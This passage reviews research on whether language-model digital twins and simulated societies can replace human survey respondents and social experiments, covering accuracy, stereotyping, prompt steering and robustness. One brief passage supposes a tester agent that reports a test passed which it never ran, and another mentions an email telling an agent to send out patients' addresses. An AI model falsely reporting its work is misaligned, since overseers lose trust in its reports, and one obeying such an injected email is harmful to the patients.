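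*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a September 2026 report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared synthetic surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of the public. The researchers gave AI models profiles of the people they were to portray, and examined how the results varied between models. Pew's answer to the title question was "Not Really". The synthetic surveys contained both exaggerated differences and near-unanimous answers, and they estimated the public mood poorly. They were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

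*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, describes synthetic respondents that exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling also warns that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Pew has a stake in the question, since it regards speaking to the public as essential to measuring opinion. But its findings match what Park and colleagues, who have the opposite interest, measured in agents that had only demographic details.

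### Simulated people who are too consistent

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) ran a series of studies comparing digital twins with the people they were modeled on, and specified the comparisons in advance. They found five distortions: the twins fell back on stereotypes, differed too little from one another, represented some social groups less accurately than others, showed political bias, and behaved too rationally.

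Park and colleagues retested several of these findings on their own participants. They first had the model answer the survey with no information about whom it was portraying. Agents given demographic details matched these default answers 75% of the time, but matched the real person's answers only 61% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey data matched the default answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. This suggests that the demographic agents were mostly the same respondent under different descriptions, while the agents with more data showed some individuality. Neither kind showed much political lean.

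They also measured distortions across the whole sample.

| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of an experimental effect, relative to the real one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

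A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict another, and 1 means that one answer fully predicts the other. Real people hold odd combinations of views, so their answers to different questions are only loosely related. The simulated people's answers are more closely related, so someone who used them to study political polarisation would find much more of it than there is, even with the interviews.

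The last row covers the five experiments, in which researchers change one thing, such as whether a harmful act was intentional, and measure how people respond. The agents were good at telling large effects from small ones. With the interview and survey data, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92, although five experiments are very few. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required. In one experiment, the agents with demographic details showed an effect even though the real participants showed no clear one.

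Richer data closed about half of the gap to real people on most of these measures, but they don't guarantee a faithful twin. The Columbia twins drew on people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and were still distorted. One possible reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' best agents answered survey questions using other answers from the same surveys. Park and colleagues acknowledge that those answers were similar to the ones being predicted. The Columbia studies, by contrast, covered topics further from the earlier questions, such as how people respond to misinformation.

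### Familiar questions and new ones

Only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and messages and complete an interview, so pollsters have a strong reason to hope that synthetic respondents work. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four attempts by the survey company Verasight. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits commercially when synthetic surveys fail, but it published its methods and prompts in detail and reported where the synthetic answers were good.

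The most elaborate attempt, THESEUS, drew 1,000 profiles from US census data and used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to give each profile a party, an ideology and a past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The simulated share choosing an answer differed from the real share by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

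The error varied widely between questions. THESEUS missed by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and by 1.8 on which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress, about as close as another real poll of 1,000 people would come. It missed by 11 points on a choice between taxes and spending, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela. Party loyalty largely determines the answers to the first two questions, and pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval that a model could learn from. A new poll also adds least on those two questions. In an earlier attempt, with 52 questions on subjects including health, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points.

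Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the agents all shared the same faults. Giving them current news made most answers worse. The agents treated the news as an instruction about what to think, and their answers converged.

As in the invented fare poll, errors in the groups partly cancelled out in the total. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans. But these errors were the opposite of those Pew found, because THESEUS pulled both parties towards an even split and so made them too similar. If real support in two equal groups is 20% and 80%, a simulation that puts it at 40% and 60% also gets the total of 50% right.

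How researchers ask for answers may explain some of this disagreement. A model that has to pick one answer for each persona tends to pick the typical one, which exaggerates the differences between groups, while a model that gives probabilities can put some weight on less typical answers. Verasight's first attempt asked for one prediction from each persona and exaggerated both sides of a question about housing. THESEUS asked for probabilities. It also assigned party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which probably produced too many people with unusual combinations, such as conservative Democrats, and so made the parties look more alike. Synthetic results can err in either direction, so researchers can't correct them by assuming that they always err in the same one.

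### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races with averages of real polls from the same day. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 election so that the model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, could not simply repeat results from its training data. The company drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table that matched the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party support, and asked the model how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

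| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The error is the root mean square of the misses, which gives extra weight to large ones. If a candidate wins by 12 points against a forecast margin of 4, the miss is 8 points.

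Real polls did better on all three measures, but not by a wide margin. Much of each error is a lean that all the races share. Removing it leaves the error that varies from race to race:

√(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 for the synthetic forecasts

√(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 for the polls

A difference of about one point across 14 races in a single year is too small to show how much better polls are in general, but it is evidence against any claim that synthetic polls are now more accurate. The comparison also favors the synthetic method in one respect, because vote choice depends heavily on party, where THESEUS did best.

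The polls were also inaccurate. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that national polls in the last three weeks put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, which the party was on course to win by about 14. Morris, who is also an author of Verasight's studies, mainly blames the pollsters' guesses about who would vote. The synthetic forecasts erred most for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona's past vote and party give the model little information about these people, and a population matched to the previous election may be slow to reflect a change in who votes.

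Verasight also compared its synthetic voters with a large survey of real ones. The synthetic voters mostly got the direction of differences between groups right but understated how large those differences were, as in THESEUS. They were not a full replacement for polling, because the party figures that shaped the personas came from people who had answered Pew's questions.

### Companies that sell synthetic answers

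Companies that sell synthetic respondents have the opposite interest from Verasight, and their favourable results deserve the same caution. *AI polls are fake polls* describes two of them. Aaru feeds its agents the news that the people they represent would probably see. Electric Twin uses its customers' data, perhaps on 5,000 people, to predict how those people would answer another question. Park and colleagues' agents did a similar task fairly well, so Electric Twin's product is plausible. A buyer would still want to know whether the test questions were really new, how large the errors were within groups, and how well a much simpler method would have done.

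Comparison with simple methods can make a good result look more modest. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that starts from a conventional estimate and lets a language model adjust it. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting an unchanged answer as half right, against 76.8% for a statistical model. On survey questions left out of training, its simulated distribution of answers differed from the real one by 4.5%, so about one answer in 22 would have to change to make them match. Using the national figure instead would have given a difference of 5.6%. The system was better and could run on a laptop, but most of its accuracy was available without simulating anyone. The omitted questions also came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training.

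Repeating a synthetic survey shows little about how real people would answer, so it can't replace a comparison with them. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks, with real respondents and with synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to the summary in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier answers without becoming equally good at reproducing human ones.

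### Which uses the evidence supports

Morris and colleagues call synthetic answers predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. The distinction matters most when nothing will later show whether the prediction was right. Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that a forecaster doesn't need to talk to anyone to predict an election, because the ballot count is a definite quantity. The count shows within days if the forecast was bad. An error in an estimate of how many passengers support a fare can go unnoticed for years unless someone asks the passengers. Presenting that estimate to the public as the passengers' opinion raises further problems.

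The evidence best supports using synthetic respondents to prepare for research with people. They can help a researcher try out a questionnaire, look for answers the options leave out, or choose which of ten messages to test first. A mistake at this stage wastes some effort, and the real survey will usually reveal it. The agents' success in ranking experimental effects also supports this use, though researchers should not rely on the agents' estimates of effect size to decide how many people to recruit.

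Researchers can also reasonably use digital twins to extend a survey of people who have already answered many questions, provided that the new questions are similar to the earlier ones and the real participants answer some of them too. This saves money only if the twins are used a lot, because the data are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

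The evidence is much weaker for opinions about recent events, differences between groups, and decisions about money. The transport authority's question involves all three, since the fare is new, shift workers and office staff will respond differently, and passengers will pay it. The authority could use its 500 agents to improve the questionnaire, then send it to real commuters in both groups. Their answers would still leave out the effects of crowding.

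## Whether a simulated society supports claims about a real one

The transport authority has to simulate its 500 commuters together to capture crowding, so it can't check the result one person at a time. Even if every agent chooses its train for a sensible reason, the simulated city may react to the fare quite differently from the real one.

### Believable agents

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent people. In 22 of them, the main evidence was a subjective judgment that the simulation looked right, and 15 offered no other evidence. The judges were experts, paid raters, the researchers themselves or sometimes another language model. Other studies noted that the agents formed echo chambers or followed the crowd, as people do, but didn't measure how closely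 the agents' behavior matched people's. One person classified all 35 studies, so another reader might have counted slightly differently.

Believability mostly concerns individual agents. In Smallville, the judges rated the residents' interview answers, not whether news of a party would reach 12 of 24 neighbours in a real town within two days. An agent can explain convincingly why it passed on a rumour even if far too many agents are passing it on. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which researchers gave some comments an early like or dislike. The agents followed these votes more strongly than people do. Someone who read only the agents' comments could easily miss the difference.

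About half of the studies used some objective outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But that evidence often had little to do with the study's claim. For example, showing that agents' posts read like human ones does little to support a claim about how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share. The researcher needs to compare how often agents and people share what they see. Matching a famous social pattern is also weak evidence, because the language model was probably trained on the research that made the pattern famous.

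### The right pattern from the wrong mechanism

Suppose two simulations of the commuters both reproduce the 10% fall in peak travel that followed an earlier fare rise. In one, office staff with flexible hours take a later train. In the other, low-paid workers switch to the bus. If the authority now offers low-paid workers a discount, the first simulation predicts almost no change and the second predicts that many of them will return to the train. Because both simulations reproduce the earlier fall, the authority can't use that match to choose between them.

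In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce people's skill at multiplication, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues sort simulations into four levels according to what the researcher has specified and supported.

| Level | What the researcher provides | Example: polarisation on a social network |
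|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply, and the researcher watches |
| 1 | A defined pattern to reproduce | Opinions form clusters, and raters find the posts believable |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, tied to parts of the simulation | The feed drives users apart by promoting posts they already agree with |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis and the parts | Opinions come from a survey, and weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation, as earlier studies found |

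A level 1 simulation can be enough to show that something is possible, or to forecast it under familiar conditions. To predict the effect of changing the feed, the researcher needs to know what the feed does. Even poor evidence would qualify for level 3, so each research field has to decide how much evidence it requires.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that many researchers defend their agents at length and then treat this as support for the simulated society. In older agent-based models, a working agent was only the starting point. A simulated commuter may correctly remember yesterday's crowded train even if the passengers as a whole respond to crowding unrealistically.

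A researcher can test a proposed mechanism inside the simulation by adding it and seeing what changes. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) first build a baseline without the mechanism. They record which way they expect the outcome to move, then add one sentence to every agent's persona, such as a preference for living in a mixed neighbourhood, and change nothing else. They repeat each comparison with different models and wordings. Of the 23 sentences they tested in four simulated settings, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

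Liu and colleagues also read the records of what the agents did, which can rule out an explanation even when the outcome moves as predicted. In one setting, generosity was supposed to spread as agents saw what their partners gave. Some of the added sentences changed contributions in the very first round, before any agent had seen a partner, so imitation couldn't have caused that change. Differently worded sentences that expressed the same dislike of inequality sometimes moved the outcome in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, not for replacing those tests.

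### An audit of 576 simulations

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* is the largest check on how researchers design such simulations, covering 576 studies from 350 papers published since December 2022. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or character | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
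| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence about real people | 36.1% |

Each percentage excludes studies that reported too little to judge. Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six requirements, while 91.1% clearly failed at least one. Some tests were lenient. For example, a study met the profile requirement if its agents had any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a job or a personality.

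The unawareness test measures hypothesis recognition, a model's ability to tell from its instructions what an experiment is testing. The auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the study was about and what result to expect. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases involving games of strategy, such as games where players choose whether to cooperate. An agent that recognises a famous experiment may act out the published result.

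In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing a shopkeeper, so the 65.2% is the rate at which recognition could affect a result, and the actual rate may be lower.

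The auditors used the same six models to check each study's prompts for steering, meaning wording that pushed agents towards the behaviour under study. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed moderately with human judges (average kappa 0.49, range 0.24 to 0.61). They often flagged ordinary personality traits as steering, which would make the 50.6% too high. But many papers did not publish all their prompts, so the audit may also have missed some steering.

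Researchers can have good reason to shape agents' behaviour through instructions. Schelling wrote his pieces' preferences into the rules and studied what followed from them. A researcher can likewise tell agents to be selfish to learn how selfish people would share a resource. But it is a mistake to write a behaviour into the prompt and then report it as emergent.

### Five findings, tested again

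The auditors also reproduced five published experiments and changed the features that broke their principles.

In the first, which concerned fake news, the original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the false stories fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. With reworded prompts, the difference was 16.1 percentage points. The instruction clearly caused much of the effect, though not all of it. When the claims were scientific, such as a false one about hurricanes at the equator, agents without the instruction behaved unlike a real public, and in nearly every run all of them rejected the claim within five rounds.

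Another experiment tested the theory of social balance, which predicts that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original experiment, agents saw a list of who liked whom, and some explicitly cited the theory in their reasoning. When the auditors had agents work out one another's loyalties from conversation instead, the share of balanced trios fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, because agents often kept both friends and merely remarked on the tension. Even the 60.7% is weak evidence that the agents sought balance. If relationships are always mutual, five of the eight possible combinations in a trio count as balanced, so deciding each relationship by coin flip would make 62.5% of trios balanced on average.

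In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents told to be as accurate as possible passed on a message one after another. The meaning decayed significantly faster when agents didn't have that instruction. Agents without it did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the test only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so it doesn't show that these two groups behaved alike.

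The fourth experiment tested whether agents follow the crowd. Originally, an agent read a tally of how many others had chosen each answer, although no other agents were present. When the auditors replaced the tally with a group discussion, the tendency to follow the crowd weakened, and in some set-ups it disappeared. The odds of an agent changing its answer were 1.54 times as high with the tally as with the discussion. For example, if 30% of agents changed their answer after a discussion, about 40% would do so after reading the tally.

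The auditors reproduced the main finding of the fifth experiment, in which new agents joined a social network one by one and chose friends, and a few agents ended up with very many friends. The original prompts listed how many friends everyone had, which hinted at the theory that popular people attract more friends. The auditors hid these numbers and had the agents get to know one another by talking, and a few agents still became very popular. The exponents that describe how quickly high friend counts become rare were 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. That margin was wide because the auditors used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500 to save money.

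The results show that a reader can't tell from a published pattern alone whether it came from the agents' interaction or from a sentence in the prompt. They don't show what proportion of the 576 studies would fail, because the auditors chose these five papers partly for their available code, and each had broken at least one principle while claiming that its agents resembled people. They also don't show which version of an experiment is closer to human behaviour, because that requires a comparison with people.

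### The same persona as a paragraph or a list

A finding is robust if it survives reasonable changes in the model, wording and design. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested for robustness in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player therefore always scores more by defecting, although two cooperators each score more than two defectors.

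Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game. Every persona described a strategic player who wants the highest score, but the format was a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by at most about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves had little effect.

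Ye and colleagues organise the choices that researchers should vary into a scheme called TRAILS, which has three levels.

- **Agent:** the model, the persona and the memory. The commuters' personas could be lists instead of paragraphs.
- **Interaction:** who meets whom, and what they see. A commuter could learn how full every train was, or only its own.
- **System:** the population and its surroundings. The city could have more shift workers or fewer trains.

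Some of these changes should affect the result. If more commuters have flexible hours, more of them will probably avoid the peak fare. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. When like-minded agents started out slightly better connected, the share of contact between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. This helps show when echo chambers form, and the researcher should limit the claim to those conditions. But if a finding disappears when someone reformats a paragraph as a list, the finding depends on how the researcher built the simulation.

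A simulation needs more testing when it is used to support a stronger claim. Researchers who use simulated commuters only to suggest possible reactions to a fare should check that each idea doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or run. To argue that crowding rather than cost makes passengers change trains, they should also vary the agents' personas, memory and interactions, and how they measure the result. A decision to cut the timetable needs the strongest tests, because a wrong prediction would leave passengers stranded.

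Testing every combination of five design choices with three options each takes 7,290 simulations, at 30 runs for each of the 243 combinations. Changing one choice at a time takes 11 versions and 330 simulations, but misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting the untested ones. A finding that holds across the tested versions can still be wrong about people, since all the models may share the same mistake.

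### A similar group made of different individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with people in an earlier experiment, which is a much better standard of comparison than most studies have. In that experiment, hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The agents were put in the same positions, with the same payoffs. The prompts called the two moves green and brown to make it harder for a model to recognise the game.

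The nine models tested behaved very differently, so the rest of the study used a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation on a regular grid was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it made little difference whether the network was a regular grid or had some highly connected players. On the grid, the agents cooperated 29% of the time, somewhat less than people's 37%. Some similarity in the average was to be expected, because the model was chosen for it.

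The agents matched people less well at the level of individual players. On the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people but only 7 among agents. Fewer agents than people habitually cooperated or habitually defected. People's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the relationship depended on their own last move. For agents the slope was often steeper, and on the grid, after an agent had defected, it ran in the opposite direction from people's.

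Since some of the human participants may have played at random, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This brought some of the group's fluctuations closer to the human ones, but the remaining agents still followed the wrong rule. The simulated group average might be good enough to forecast a similar game, but not to decide where in the network to place a few reliable cooperators to encourage cooperation. A planner would need the rule people follow for that, because the plan depends on how neighbours react.

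### How much evidence 1,000 agents provide

A large simulated population can make a result look more certain than it is, because agents influence one another when they talk or react to the same conditions, such as crowded trains. In a simulation of commuters, a rumour of a strike that happens to start early in one run may push hundreds of them in the same direction.

Suppose there are *n* agents and the average correlation between two agents in the same run is *r*. Their average answer then varies from run to run as much as an average of this many independent agents:

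*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.05, the result is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 20.

Adding agents to a single simulation barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.05 between agents, one run can never carry more information than 20 independent agents would. Running more simulations does help. Ten separate runs of 100 agents carry as much information as about 168 independent agents, although a town of 100 may not behave like a town of 1,000.

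Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured this kind of dependence. Eight copies of one model received private briefings and spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion. Copies that wrote only to themselves for 30 rounds also shifted, though somewhat less, so part of the change came from writing at length.

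Across four sets of runs, the correlation between agents ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the highest value, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. Because other values were low, researchers have to measure the correlation instead of assuming it. Zheng and colleagues advise treating each interacting population as a single observation, however many agents it contains. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but don't correct any mistake the model makes about commuters.

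### What the transport authority would need to check

Larooij and Törnberg's minimum standard for validation requires a test that concerns the model's purpose, uses evidence from people, and gives a result that holds over repeated runs.

1. Before running anything, the researcher writes down the claim and how accurate it must be. If the authority would cut the timetable only if at least 15% of passengers moved, an error of ten points is too large.
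2. She simulates an earlier fare rise and compares the result with ticket-gate records that she did not use to build the agents. Unpublished records are best, because the model can't have learned them in training.
3. She checks whether a simple method, such as assuming that passengers will respond as they did last time, predicts the records equally well. She also uses Itkin's check for patterns that the surrounding code produces by itself.
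4. She compares shift workers and office staff separately, and checks whether simulated passengers respond to a crowded train as real ones do the next morning.
5. She removes instructions that hint at the expected answer, and asks a separate copy of the model what the study is testing.
6. She repeats the whole simulation with other models, wordings and designs, and reports how much the results vary between runs.
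7. She records a prediction for the new fare, and the authority tries it on one line.

A simulation that passes only some of these tests may still be useful. If it predicts the total well but gets shift workers wrong, the authority could use it to estimate revenue from another rise of about the same size, but not to design a discount for people who can't choose their hours.

The trial on one line would be the strongest test because it involves real passengers and the actual fare. It would not answer the citywide question by itself, since some passengers could avoid the higher fare by walking to another line. If a simulation correctly predicted how many passengers switched lines, the authority would have some reason to trust the simulation's estimate for a city where every line charges the same fare.

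## Model traits that help a team and distort a simulation

Language models share some faults because of how companies build them. A company first trains a base model to predict text, then uses post-training to teach it to follow instructions, answer correctly, stay polite and decline harmful requests. Nearly all of this helps the dental practice's programming team. But a model that portrays 500 commuters also has to portray people who are mistaken, rude or dishonest, and who differ from one another.

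### Answers that are too accurate

Knowing more facts rarely makes an agent less useful to a programming team. For example, an agent that knows when British clocks change can write a program that sends reminders at the right hour. But a simulated commuter who knows the price of every ticket may imitate a passenger poorly, because many passengers have only a rough idea of what they pay.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, measured this problem with what they called Turing Experiments, which test whether a model can reproduce the results of a study with many participants. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for one person. The program gives the model the start of a record about, say, "Ms. Olson", and the model completes it with what she did. In three of the four experiments, larger models came closer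 to the human results.

The fourth experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds. In an early study, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was less than 1% off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. On five questions from an earlier human study, the median answer from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers were identical. Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspected that training for truthfulness caused it, because older models didn't show it, but they didn't test this.

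The distortion has persisted in later models. The Columbia twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* ran on GPT-4.1 and were given their human counterparts' results on many cognitive tests, yet they still tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. They reproduced the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. A twin can therefore seem as irrational as a person in a famous experiment and still be too rational about something new, such as the fare.

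A more capable model doesn't reliably simulate people better. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano simulated these attitudes better than the larger GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5's results.

### Agents that agree too easily

A team needs some agreeableness, since an agent that never accepts a correction is no use to the others. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) prompted debating agents to show eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy. In debates without a judge, groups did worst when every agent was highly agreeable and best when they mixed the two types.

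Agents can agree too readily even without such a prompt. Yao and colleagues had pairs of Llama 3.3 agents answer common-sense questions. When only one agent started with the right answer, the pair failed to agree on it 86% of the time, either settling on a wrong answer or never agreeing. Pairs answered 83.7% of all questions correctly, slightly less than the 85.0% for a single agent. Telling agents that correct answers are rewarded may not help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents told this abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones no less often.

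In a simulation, agreeable agents make the population too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Customers played by GPT-4o were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, while people complained. The people were also playing roles, so real customers with money at stake might be even harder to please.

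However, a model that is polite in conversation may not cooperate in a game. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven models in repeated games where copies of the same model chose whether to cooperate. When the agents could see the last 40 rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base versions. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that post-training makes agents too nice in every respect.

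### Reluctance to portray harm

Refusals protect a team's users but can distort a simulation. If an email tells the dental practice's agent to send someone the other patients' addresses, the agent should decline. In the transport authority's case, a higher fare will tempt some passengers to travel without a ticket, and if every simulated passenger pays, the authority will overestimate its revenue.

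Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model deducted points whenever a character acted out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good people and egoists, and ordinary selfishness matters more than villainy when simulating fare dodging. Models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits.

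Yi and colleagues blame safety training. This is plausible, but they compared models from different companies, not the same model before and after safety training. Their scores for individual traits are also less clear-cut than the averages, since models lost about as many points for loyal paragons as for manipulative egoists.

Models can portray nastiness when a prompt describes it in enough detail. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate four eight-year-old boys in eight scenes, such as a push during an argument. One boy, Alex, lashes out when provoked, and another, Bailey, calmly hurts others to get what he wants. Over 1,920 runs, Alex's anger averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Bailey's 1.4, and Bailey showed almost no sympathy.

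Those differences were already in the prompts, which describe Alex as overwhelmed by his feelings and Bailey as feeling no remorse. A language model did the scoring, and the statistical tests compared the simulated boys with one another, not with real children. The study shows that a model can play a cruel child when asked to, but not how often children are cruel. The transport researcher could similarly write fare dodgers into her personas, but she would then be partly assuming how many there are.

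### A simulated liar and a deceptive team member

Suppose an agent playing a passenger without a ticket tells a simulated inspector that the ticket machine was broken. The passenger is lying to the inspector, but the portrayal is accurate if real fare dodgers make such excuses about as often as the simulated ones do. The lie doesn't mislead the researcher, because the log shows that the passenger never went near the machine.

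A tester agent on the dental practice's team might report that the program passed a test the agent never ran. The programmer and the practice would then rely on a false report, and patients might be double-booked. This is a fault even if the agent is convincing as a lazy tester, because nobody wanted it to portray one.

Lies can be faults in a simulation too. An agent with an honest persona shouldn't invent excuses at the ticket barrier. If the researcher asks the agents which train they took so that she can record the day's results, a false answer corrupts her data even when the agent's persona is a habitual liar, so she should take such facts from the log.

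A model can play a liar without changing what it treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models' internal representations of truth after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Training a model to play a character often changed its speech much more than those representations. But one method of character training began to change what a larger model treated as true, so a fluent performance doesn't show whether the model's view of the world has changed.

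### Copies that behave alike

Uniform copies make a team easier to manage. An engineer who has tested an instruction on one copy has a fair idea of how the other 15 will respond. But copies share blind spots, so they add little when the task needs a second opinion.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated how many independent agents a debating team is worth as it grows. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, the estimate levelled off at about 1.2 for teams from a single model family and about 1.9 for teams that mixed three families. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and personas outperformed 16 identical ones.

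A simulated population that is too uniform lacks some of the variation the researcher wants to study. The Columbia twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures, and Pew's synthetic respondents were sometimes nearly unanimous. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. However, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models largely preserve which social groups vary most in well-being, even though they greatly understate how much people vary. The transport authority might therefore use such a simulation to identify which groups of commuters are most divided over the fare and interview more of them, but not to measure how divided they are.

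In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) looked for free riders, who take from a shared resource regardless of what others do. They found none among 540 agents running on three models, although roughly 30% of people in human samples behave this way. They argue that a model trained to predict text has never had anything at stake. But they acknowledge that their game gave agents no reason to free-ride, because every request was granted in full and no agent's share depended on another's. The human figure also comes from a different game.

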